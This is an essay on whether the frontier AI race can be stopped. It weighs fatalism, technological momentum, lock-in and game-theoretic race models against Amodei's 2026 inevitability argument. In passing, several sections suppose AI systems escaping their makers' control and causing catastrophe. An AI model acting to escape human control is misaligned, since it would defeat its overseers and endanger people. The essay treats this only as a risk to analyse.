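# Do argument and democratic choice still matter if the AI race cannot be stopped?

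## What it means to say that there is no choice about AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres, so the field has stayed small, and most of it is in these two countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that China is "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* excerpted at length in January 2026.

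The companies are working towards more powerful systems than they now sell. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run in millions of copies. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He worries that humans might lose control of such systems, and that people might use them for biological attacks or to seize power. The most extreme of these worries is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

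Many people, whether or not they share these fears, believe that nobody can do much about AI's arrival. The inevitability claim, in its plain form, is that people will build advanced AI at roughly the present pace, whatever anyone argues or decides. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) finds versions of this claim in business, science, universities and national security. Its proponents in all four fields say roughly that the time for scepticism has passed, and that those who resist are as hopeless as the hand weavers who fought the mechanical loom. Eisikovits classes the claim as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it.

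Some of these versions are about using AI, and others are about developing it. Whether a firm must adopt AI or fall behind is a separate question from whether anyone should train the next model. Similarly, a country could keep chatbots out of every classroom without delaying the development of frontier AI. The inevitability claim is about development, and the argument for it is roughly as follows.

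1. Momentum carries the technology on. Money, skills, institutions and habits have gathered round AI and keep its development going.
2. Rivals punish whoever slows down. A company or country that holds back loses its place to one that does not.
3. So no decision alters the outcome.
4. So argument and votes about AI are idle.

The premises about momentum and rivalry both contain a good deal of truth, but the inferences drawn from them are flawed. The premise about rivalry concerns a party that slows down while the others carry on, whereas "no decision" also rules out a decision that all the rivals take together. The last step also depends on an unstated premise, that arguing and voting are worth the effort only if they change whether or how fast advanced AI arrives. Even if it will arrive on schedule, people still have to settle who controls it, how carefully its makers test it and who pays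 for the damage. At most, the argument would make it pointless to dispute whether and how fast AI comes.

### Persuading, deliberating, bargaining, forcing

"Argument and votes" lumps together several ways of getting other people to act differently, and the inevitability claim does not threaten them all equally.

Rational persuasion is changing someone's belief or choice by giving reasons and evidence that the person can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from coercion and manipulation, using the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. Irving is trying to persuade her if he gives her reasons, but he is manipulating her if he exaggerates the advantages or plays on one of her fears. The border between persuasion and manipulation is not sharp. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent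 survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, is telling the truth but may still steer the patient's choice. Anyone who gives a probability of an AI catastrophe faces the same problem.

Deliberation is collective reasoning among equals, meant to lead to a binding or advisory decision. The political theorist Simone Chambers, quoted in the online encyclopaedia Politika, adds that participants must be "willing to revise preferences in light of discussion". Voting does not require this, so an electorate can vote on AI without having deliberated about it. An assembly can also deliberate for months without having the power to decide anything.

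In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling says that in bargaining, each side has some control over what the other wants, and each can get more by compromise or exchange than by taking matters into its own hands. The bargaining may be rude and may include threats. A party uses force instead when it takes what it wants and ignores the other's wishes. The political theorist Jon Elster distinguished arguing from bargaining by the test each must pass. As quoted in *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates*, he held that arguments must meet "criteria of validity", meaning that they are sound, while threats and promises must meet "criteria of credibility", meaning that listeners believe the speaker will carry them out.

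The head of a frontier AI company may accept every argument about the danger and still keep developing the technology, because no competitor has made a credible promise to stop. Such a person needs assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the others will keep to an agreement, rather than another argument about the danger.

### Three things "no choice" can mean

Suppose only two developers can build advanced AI, and each can either continue or stop. Someone who says there is no choice may mean that AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Or they may mean that neither developer can prevent it alone, though the two could together.

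| What the developers do | If the outcome is fixed | If each is powerless alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both carry on | AI arrives | AI arrives |
| One stops, the other carries on | AI arrives | AI arrives |
| Both stop | AI arrives | AI does not arrive |

The columns differ only in the bottom row. A developer that assumes its rival will continue never considers that row, so the two situations look identical to it. This is probably why people move so easily from one to the other.

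A third meaning is that an alternative exists and somebody could take it, but they would lose too much by doing so, such as revenue or a military advantage. It is normal to say "We have no choice" in that position, although it is strictly speaking false.

If AI development really is a race, the rivalry supports only the claim that each party is powerless alone. One vote almost never decides a national election, but elections still have effects. Momentum can mean that sunk money and settled habits make it harder to change course, which supports the claim about cost. It can also mean that AI develops by a logic of its own that human decisions do not affect. This second meaning would support a fixed outcome, but it is a much stronger claim, and evidence of heavy investment does not establish it.

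The four-step argument seems plausible because of the modest meanings of "no choice", but its conclusion requires the extreme one. If the outcome is fixed, it is pointless for anyone to try to change it by argument. If each party is only powerless alone, pressing a single company to stop may be useless, at least as a way of preventing AI, but there is still good reason to press all the companies to agree to stop. If stopping is possible but would mean sacrificing too much, argument is most useful, because "too much" is a judgement. It depends on how likely the harm is and who would bear the losses, and people can be wrong about both.

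Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which, along with the social media on them, came to seem a fact of life over some fifteen years. Then data emerged about harm to teenagers' mental health, especially that of girls, and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. "What seemed fixed turned out to be alterable," he writes. The example works well when "no choice" means that the alternative demands too great a sacrifice, since schools could always have banned phones and evidence changed what people were willing to give up. It is much weaker when the obstacle is rivalry, because a district that bans phones loses little or nothing to a neighbour that allows them, and nobody stopped making phones. Eisikovits himself grants that the argument from competition has "real purchase" in national security, but he objects that it plays down the possibility of working with adversaries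 on limits, which amounts to leaving out the bottom row.

### Amodei's statement of January 2026

All three meanings appear within three paragraphs near the end of Amodei's essay, where he writes that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable" and gives several reasons.

One reason he gives is that the formula for powerful AI is very simple. He says powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". This wording suggests a fixed outcome, but the simplicity of the formula is weak support for one. A formula that is easy to find explains why many people could build powerful AI, but it doesn't show that it would be built if they all declined. The formula also requires a vast amount of computation, and governments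 can withhold the chips that provide it.

Amodei's next reasons concern rivalry between companies and between countries. If one company does not build powerful AI, he says, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. Given the value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal, he cannot see how anyone could convince them to stop. This is probably the most serious argument in the passage. But it is an argument that each side is powerless alone, and it depends on two things that could turn out otherwise: the lack of enforcement, and a prediction, based on Chinese leaders' incentives, of how they would respond to a real offer. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei faults those who think that AI will inevitably destroy humanity for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument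 about high-level incentives" for proof. It is hard to see why the same caution should not apply to forecasts about governments.

Finally, the money at stake, "literally trillions of dollars per year", makes even simple measures hard to pass. Amodei calls this the trap: the prize is so glittering that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint. He does not claim that restraint is impossible.

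His next recommendation shows which meanings he can consistently hold. He sees a path to a "slight moderation" in which democracies deny autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need. This is closer to force than to persuasion or bargaining, since it works whether or not the other side agrees. It would slow the autocracies by a few years, and the democracies could use part of that lead to build more carefully, with a common legal framework to manage the race among their own companies. This plan makes sense only if the outcome isn't fixed. If governments can slow a country by withholding chips, and law can hold competing companies to a more careful pace, then decisions affect the pace, and the dispute is about how much restraint is attainable and what would have to be given up for it.

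Amodei does not regard the result as settled either. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and he leaves open the possibility that stronger evidence of danger will one day justify much more significant action. His essay runs to 38 pages, by Axios's count, and its declared purpose is to jolt people awake, so he presumably thinks argument can make a difference. Eisikovits advises readers to notice who calls AI inevitable, since companies that depend on its adoption gain when the public believes it. Amodei runs such a company, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it. He changed his position on slowing down later in the year.

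### The idle argument

The inference from "it will happen anyway" to "there is no point in doing anything" is more than two thousand years old. Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC, translated by H. Rackham in 1942) applies it to illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you will not recover either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

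Cicero explains that philosophers named this the idle argument because people who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life. He adds that the same argument can be made without assuming fate, by supposing only that the sentence "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

The idle argument proves too much when it is applied to AI instead of illness. If AI is bound to arrive, it will arrive whether or not anyone argues against it, so opponents have no reason to speak. By the same reasoning, it will arrive whether or not Anthropic trains another model, so the engineers have no reason to work. Nobody in the industry draws that second conclusion, and people tend to apply the argument only to the other side's efforts.

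The classic reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC and believed firmly in fate. He separated simple facts from complex ones. Socrates' death on a certain day is a simple fact, because he will die then whatever he does. The birth of Laius's son Oedipus is a complex one, because even if it is fated, it comes about through Laius sleeping with a woman, so nobody can say it will happen whether or not he does. Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "condestinate", in Rackham's translation, meaning that they are fated together. Calling the doctor may be as fated as getting well, and the patient may get well because the doctor came.

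The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says that this reply "seems exactly right". The error lies in the words "whether or not", because an outcome may be settled in advance and still depend on what people do. The fact that a patient will recover does not imply that the patient would have recovered without treatment.

However fatalism is defined, "the outcome is settled" and "the outcome is the same whatever anyone does" are separate claims, and only the second would make argument pointless. Even some reference works blur them. *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, edited by Ted Honderich, defines fatalism as the belief that deliberation and action are pointless because the future will be the same whatever we do. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes and rejects this definition. It argues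 that fatalists need not think action is ineffectual, because if precautions save someone's life, the precautions were fated to save it.

Even if the future is already settled, that gives no one a reason to give up on persuasion. Suppose that causes already in place will lead the United States and China to sign a limit on training frontier AI models in some future year. Those causes may include officials on both sides reading the evidence and changing their minds, in which case there would be no treaty without the arguments. If no treaty is coming, the reason may be that nobody made the case well enough.

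A poor chance of success does not make deliberation pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism discusses Aristotle's example of commanders debating whether to fight at sea tomorrow. Adverse winds may keep the fleet in harbour and make the discussion useless, but planning is not irrational just because plans sometimes fail. Deliberation is senseless only when the alternative is impossible, as it would be to debate what to do if 2 + 2 equalled 5 tomorrow. Most claims that slowing AI is hopeless are predictions that obstacles will get in the way, and they do not establish that success is impossible.

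The logician Diodorus Cronus held that only what is true or will be true is possible, so whatever never happens was never possible. Chrysippus disagreed, saying that a jewel can be broken even if nobody ever breaks it. Amodei comes close to Diodorus's mistake when he remarks that the last few years should make it clear that slowing down is untenable. Those years show that nobody slowed the technology substantially. That is fairly strong evidence that slowing it is hard, but it does not show that nobody could have done it.

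Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, argued against Chrysippus that if prior causes produce everything, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. His objection concerns freedom. Even if the doctor's visit cures the patient, we can still ask whether it was up to the patient to send for the doctor. We can ask the same about a minister whom an argument persuades. Philosophers still dispute this question, but it applies to every human action, not to AI in particular. The inevitability claim depends on a separate question, which is whether the argument made a difference to what the minister did.

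Chrysippus shows that calling the doctor may be part of how the patient recovers, but not that this doctor is any good. Some patients die under the best treatment and others get well with none, and his own category of simple facts allows for outcomes that no action will change. The arrival of advanced AI is not literally one of them, since it depends on people who design models, make chips and supply electricity. That dependence may weaken. Amodei thinks AI could be building its own successors without human help within a year or two, though somebody would still have to run the data centres. A defender of inevitability can accept all this and reply that AI would not arrive if everyone stopped, but that they will not stop, whatever anyone tells them.

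This is the most defensible form of the inevitability claim, and logic alone cannot refute it. It combines two causal claims. The first is that arguments do not change what people do when their decisions determine the outcome, and the second is that when arguments do change one party's conduct, the others compensate. Either claim could be true of AI but not of another technology, and its truth could change from one year to the next. Testing them requires looking at actual decisions, and timing alone is poor evidence of what caused a decision. In the same work, Cicero warns against assuming that whatever comes before an event caused it. He went down to the Campus before he played ball there, but going down did not cause him to play. An open letter published a month before a law may not have caused it either.

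## How a technology becomes hard to stop

The first premise of the argument for inevitability is that momentum keeps AI development going. Unless technology develops by a logic of its own, this premise can't show that AI is bound to arrive, so this section starts with the writer who came closest to saying that technology does.

### Ellul's self-augmenting technique

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) used the word "technique" for all the methods, in every field, that people have worked out rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. Machines are only a small part of it. Lenin's way of running a party counts as a technique, and so does operational research, a way of analysing decisions that began in the military and spread to decisions of every kind.

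Ellul argues that technique grows because thousands of people each improve it a little. Factory workers suggest improvements and teachers adjust their lessons, and eventually there have been so many small advances that the next big step takes hardly any genius. He thinks it "might almost be maintained" that anyone who attacked the problem at that stage would solve it. As evidence, he points out that the same inventions tend to appear in several countries at once. In 1939, he says, researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached almost the same point in their work on the atom.

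He calls this process self-augmentation and gives it two laws: technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically because techniques combine. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, though many of these will be useless.

Ellul also explains why resistance fails. People who keep to traditional or moral methods must compete with "a power against which there is no efficacious defense", and they lose. Those who adopt technique win but give up their freedom to choose. The argument depends on rivalry, because a group without competitors could keep its old ways and lose only some efficiency.

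The two laws offer less support for AI's inevitability than they seem to. Ellul applies them to techniques taken as a whole and grants that any single technique may run into barriers. Frontier AI is a single technique, or at most a small family of them. Society could keep becoming more technical even if one line of development stalled or people dropped it. Ellul gives examples of owners who suppressed machines. Some bought patents on new machines and never used them, and in 1933 the buyers of the machinery from England's largest glass factory destroyed it. He took such cases as a sign that technique would one day crush capitalism, but they also show that people with a strong enough motive could keep a particular machine out of use.

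In a foreword to the American edition he denied being a fatalist: "Fatalism is not involved; it is rather a question of probability." He expected his forecast to come true if people did nothing, and he named several things that could upset it, including a general war and a growing number of people who saw the threat and resolved to assert their freedom. But he also held that one individual's acts have no influence, here and now, on social and economic mechanisms. Although his theory is the strongest of all, these statements together amount to the modest claim that each person is powerless alone.

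### Winner on drift and requirements

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) tried to explain the fear of runaway technology. He called the idea that technology follows its own course "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many intelligent people had come to believe it. His explanation includes two mechanisms, neither of which requires machines to have a will.

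One way a technology becomes hard to stop is drift. People introduce new technologies hoping they will do more than anyone planned, since pleasant surprises are much of what we mean by progress. For the same reason, they seldom plan to prevent unpleasant surprises. Winner calls this "a voluntary determinism", which serves us as long as we don't ask about the outcome too early.

The other is what he calls the technological imperative. A technology works only when its surroundings fit it, so anyone who chooses a means to an end must also supply "the entire set of means to the means". A car is no use without fuel, repair shops and roads. Winner takes a longer example from the historian David Landes. Textile machines created demand for coal and steam engines, the engines and machines needed iron, making iron took more coal, and moving all these goods required railways, which needed yet more iron.

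The chain behind frontier AI is similar. Training a model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and the data centre takes power stations and transmission lines. But these are required only if people still want the result. Winner says the chain follows "once the original choice has been made", and people can reverse that choice if they are willing to lose what they built for it. He adds that in practice people come to treat the requirements as a moral standard, so that anyone who questions them seems malicious or mad. That may well describe how some people respond to proposals to slow AI, but such attitudes are open to argument.

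Winner reports that Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected to talk of humanity in the grip of its weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner concedes that such criticisms make "a great deal of sense". Melman's remark is a good check on talk about AI's momentum because it directs attention to the people who place the orders and approve the budgets.

### Heilbroner's fixed order

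Ten years before Winner, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it depends on knowledge and skills that an earlier age must first develop. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one was not possible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner also cites simultaneous inventions and the absence of sudden leaps, such as experiments with electricity in 1500, though he admits that none of this is proof.

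Even if Heilbroner is right that technologies develop in a set order, that order doesn't determine when each step happens or oblige anyone to take it. He limits his claim to societies that are "interested in originating and applying such a technology". Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then, independently, in England, but failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them and labour was expensive.

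Amodei's remark that powerful AI almost emerges by itself fits this theory, but it does not explain why companies must build such AI by 2027 rather than 2040.

Heilbroner's essay ends by treating technological determinism as a condition that comes and goes. Technology seems to determine how society develops in periods when markets and science have freed technical change but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". He thought the problem would last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this view, weak public institutions are part of the reason technology looks unstoppable, so their weakness does not prove that institutions are useless.

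### Young systems and old ones

The word "momentum" comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) told the history of electrification. Hughes studied whole systems, including banks and power companies as well as generators. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) reports his view that the course of such a technology results from social pulls and constraints together with what the science and materials allow, and that the technology does not drive itself.

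Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a technological system's growing resistance to change. Society shapes a young system, because investors, engineers and local politicians can still alter its design or refuse it. As the system grows, it acquires specialised staff, debts and suppliers, and customers arrange their lives around it, until it shapes society more than society shapes it.

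The metaphor of momentum is a good one if we take it literally. A heavy body in motion is hard to stop, but its momentum supplies no new force, so even a modest opposing force will stop it if it acts for long enough. Hughes did not think technology was unstoppable either. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with him in American Heritage, recalls his finding that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years, and says that such episodes convinced him that technology is "quite tamable". The councils are limited evidence, though, because they only delayed electricity, and they faced a young system, which is where his theory predicts that resistance will work.

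The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker objected more fundamentally to the idea that technology has a course of its own. They edited *The Social Construction of Technological Systems* (1987) with Hughes. According to Zachary (2015), the three urged scholars to see invention and design as shaped by institutions, politics and culture, and as shaping them in turn. Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle as a fast and daring machine, while many other people saw it as simply dangerous. Because these groups disagreed about what a good bicycle was, no purely technical test could have picked the winner, and the low-wheeled design that won looks inevitable only in hindsight.

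This argument is convincing about the form a technology takes, but less convincing about whether the technology arrives at all, since people end up riding bicycles in every version of the story. For AI, it suggests that developers could have built very different systems, perhaps narrower ones or ones that serve other users, but it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented capable AI.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two camps by arguing that each can be right at its own scale. Someone who studies one design over a few years will see people making choices, as Pinch and Bijker did. Across many societies and long periods, military and economic competition selects for certain technologies. Societies that pass up a source of wealth or military strength tend either to lose ground to societies that use it or to copy them. Winner's book quotes the physicist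 Werner Heisenberg, who similarly observed that the nations where science and technology flourished became dominant, and that other nations then had to adopt both, whether or not their traditions inclined them to.

Of the mechanisms discussed so far, I think Dafoe's is the most useful to someone defending inevitability, because it explains how a technology can spread against the wishes of nearly everyone.

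The argument that competition makes a technology hard to stop has limits. The pressure comes from rivals, not from the machines themselves, so it is only as strong as the rivalry. Game theory is needed to work out whether that pressure leaves each rival only one sensible move. Competition also favours a technology only while it strengthens its owner. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would not strengthen them, although they might learn this too late. Finally, the process works over generations, so it is weak evidence about whether companies could delay next year's training runs until 2030.

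### Arthur's model of lock-in

Hughes described momentum but did not measure it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) built a simple model of lock-in, a closely related process in which an early lead makes one path so advantageous that people stop choosing the alternatives.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This may happen because makers learn from experience, as they did with supersonic aircraft, or because users benefit from using the same technology as others. The encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of the connecting railways use it.

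Take a user who values A at 6 and B at 10 before anyone has adopted either, and who gains 0.5 for every earlier adopter of the same option. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, this user compares 6 + 0.5n_A with 10 + 0.5n_B. A is the better choice when

n_A − n_B > (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8.

So the user prefers B by nature but switches to A once A leads by more than 8 adopters.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to this user | Value of B to this user | Choice |
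| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 15 | B |
| 18 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Either |
| 19 | 10 | 15.5 | 15 | A |
| 40 | 10 | 26 | 15 | A |

Suppose the example also includes an equal number of users with the opposite taste, who value A at 10 and B at 6, and the two kinds arrive in random order. While the lead is small, everyone follows their own taste, so each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Eventually, chance puts one technology 9 users ahead. From then on, both kinds of user choose the leader, and its lead only grows. With these numbers, reaching that lead takes 81 arrivals on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

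Even an observer who knew everyone's tastes perfectly could not predict which technology would win, and the winner need not be the better one. Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. One or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898, large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them, and steam never caught up. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, though Arthur advises caution about such engineering claims.

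In the model, the subsidy needed to draw users away from the leading technology also grows with its lead. A user who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 11 to choose it when A leads by 30, and more than 46 when A leads by 100. Small subsidies therefore achieve nothing after lock-in, but Arthur notes that large ones can still swing the market and drive the leader out. His other example is an island where drivers settle on one side of the road. Paying a few of them to change sides would be useless and dangerous, but a government can move everybody on the same day. Sweden did this in September 1967, when it switched all its traffic from the left to the right.

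Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI. Arthur assumes that users must replace their equipment when it wears out, so they always choose either A or B. Lock-in may therefore explain why one approach to AI has crowded out others, but not why anyone must keep building stronger systems. Arthur also assumes that the gains from adoption keep growing. If they level off, both technologies can survive. He adds that where people care about what others will adopt later, their expectations, "even if founded on very little, can become self-fulfilling".

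### Collingridge's dilemma

With increasing returns, intervention has the most effect early, before either technology is far ahead. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early action is hard to justify. People could easily control a young technology, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

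Winner gives the example of television, which children had been watching for almost thirty years before social scientists began to study how it affected them. By then, nearly every living room had a set, and an industry depended on television.

Frontier AI fits the dilemma imperfectly, because people warned of catastrophe well before the large investments came. But a warning is not the kind of knowledge Collingridge meant, and these warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. If governments wait for the stronger evidence that Amodei has in mind, acting will become harder the longer that evidence takes to arrive. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. For AI that might mean building data centres that have other uses, or not making hospitals and power grids dependent on a model that someone may later need to switch off.

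### AI's momentum in late 2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93 per cent came from data centres. Those customers therefore spent roughly $108 billion on Nvidia's equipment in three months, a rate of more than $400 billion a year, before paying for buildings or electricity.

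Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), put the proceeds at about $81 billion and the company's value after one day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. It was the largest flotation in history, and the proceeds equalled about ten weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. If the trend continues, Ellul's phrase "technique engenders itself" will be more literally true than it was in his lifetime. For now the evidence is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026),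 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

Some of this momentum is physical. The data centres and power lines exist, and their owners will want to use them whatever happens to share prices. Chips are a less durable asset than railway track, however, because newer ones soon outclass them, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips. Ellul noticed the same difficulty with industrial machines, which firms could not pay off before better ones appeared. Knowledge lasts longer than the equipment. Thousands of engineers know how to train large models, and they would still know how if a data centre closed. This is one reason delaying AI is much easier than preventing it for good.

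The rest depends on what investors expect. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), and by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above it. Assuming the number of shares did not change, that is a swing in market value of more than $600 billion in about two weeks. Investors had revised their guesses about the future, since no change in the company's buildings or chips could account for a swing that large. These guesses determine how much money the next round of data centres will attract.

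In November 2026, opponents of a pause (a temporary halt to training or improving frontier models) were arguing that it would end the investment that drives progress. Investors pay for today's data centres because they expect better models to earn the money back. If governments forbade better models, even for a year, that money might go elsewhere, suppliers would cancel their expansion and skilled staff would leave, so progress would not simply resume afterwards.

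The argument has some force as a warning that the effects of a halt meant to be short might last much longer. People who hope that AI will cure diseases have good reason to worry about that. But the argument probably overstates the damage, since companies could keep selling their existing models, and investors might wait if they believed the halt would end on schedule. Pacing, a milder policy that slows improvement without stopping it, would presumably frighten investors less.

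But this argument is inconsistent with the claim that AI is unstoppable. If a one-year halt would bring down the investment, progress depends on a widespread belief that no halt is coming, and a credible law or agreement could change that belief. The losses would fall on pension savers and construction workers as well as the companies, and they grow with each quarter that spending continues at its current rate. A government that might want to slow AI in 2028 therefore has a reason to decide early who would bear them.

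## When a race leaves a player only one move

The second premise of the argument for inevitability, that rivals punish whoever slows down, is probably true of frontier AI. Whether that makes argument useless depends on what each player stands to gain and lose. In some races, a player does best to keep going whatever the others do, so it has no reason to care about their promises. In others, it does best to slow down as long as the others do too, so a promise it believes can be enough to persuade it to slow down.

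### A worked example

Suppose two developers each choose between pacing and racing. If both pace, each gets 4. If one races alone, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. These numbers stand for money, prestige, military strength and everything else the developers care about except the danger.

Now suppose that any racing, by either of them, costs both an expected harm h, since a disaster would not spare the developer that had been careful. One player's payoffs are then:

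| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player paces | 4 | 0 − h |
| Player races | 5 − h | 2 − h |

With no danger (h = 0), a player gets more by racing whether its rival paces (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both players therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, in 1950. Assurance that the rival will pace does not help, because a player that knows this still gets more by racing.

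When h is greater than 1, racing alone yields less than the 4 that each player gets when both pace. Each player then prefers to pace if the other does, and races only out of distrust. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and leaves for the hare only if he suspects that another hunter will leave.

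The amount of trust a player needs follows from the table. If p is the probability that the rival will pace, pacing yields 4p − (1 − p)h on average, and racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p) − h. Pacing is better when

p > 2 / (1 + h).

| Expected harm h | Pace if the rival's chance of pacing exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No belief suffices |
| 1 | No belief suffices |
| 2 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 33 per cent |
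| 9 | 20 per cent |

A player that puts p at 50 per cent when h = 2 will race, because it needs 67 per cent to pace. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than the player had thought might raise h to 5, and then 50 per cent is more than enough. Grounds for trusting the rival might instead raise p to 75 per cent, which is enough even if h stays at 2. Someone who wants the player to pace can therefore argue either that AI is more dangerous or that the rival is more trustworthy than the player believes.

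Both routes can fail. Assurance achieves nothing while h is below 1. Evidence of danger achieves little if only one side accepts it, because a player that knows its rival has dismissed the evidence will expect the rival to race. This is a good reason to present the evidence in public, where each side can see that the other has seen it.

### When the rival is certain to race

When a rival races, a player gets −h by pacing and 2 − h by racing, where h is the harm. The harm is the same either way, so racing is better by 2 however large h is. A player that paces alone gives up its share of the gains without removing the danger. The head of a company can therefore accept every argument about the danger and still race.

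This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which could easily be wrong. Two developers in a hurry may well be more dangerous than one, since each could make a fatal mistake and each pushes the other to cut corners. If the second racer adds more than 2 to the expected harm, pacing becomes the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race. In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, its author similarly argues that if the loser's AI could also escape control and cause a catastrophe, then at high enough levels of risk each side would want to stop racing, whatever the other did.

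People who say "if we don't build it, they will" rarely discuss the factual question of how much a second reckless developer adds to the risk. They may be assuming that the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would determine the outcome, so only the winner's carelessness matters.

### Jervis's security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, a country that strengthens its own security often threatens others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The others arm in response, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. In terms of the worked example, each side's precautions lower the other side's p.

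Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack was also easier than defence, because a state that waited might lose everything to the first blow. AI clearly makes it hard to tell offence from defence. In April 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. Finding a flaw is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it, so a rival that hears of such a model cannot tell which its owner intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead.

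Whether AI favours the attacker is less clear. Some analysts fear it could locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even if Fearon is right, the fear could be dangerous, since a government that expects a disarming strike may decide to strike first in a crisis.

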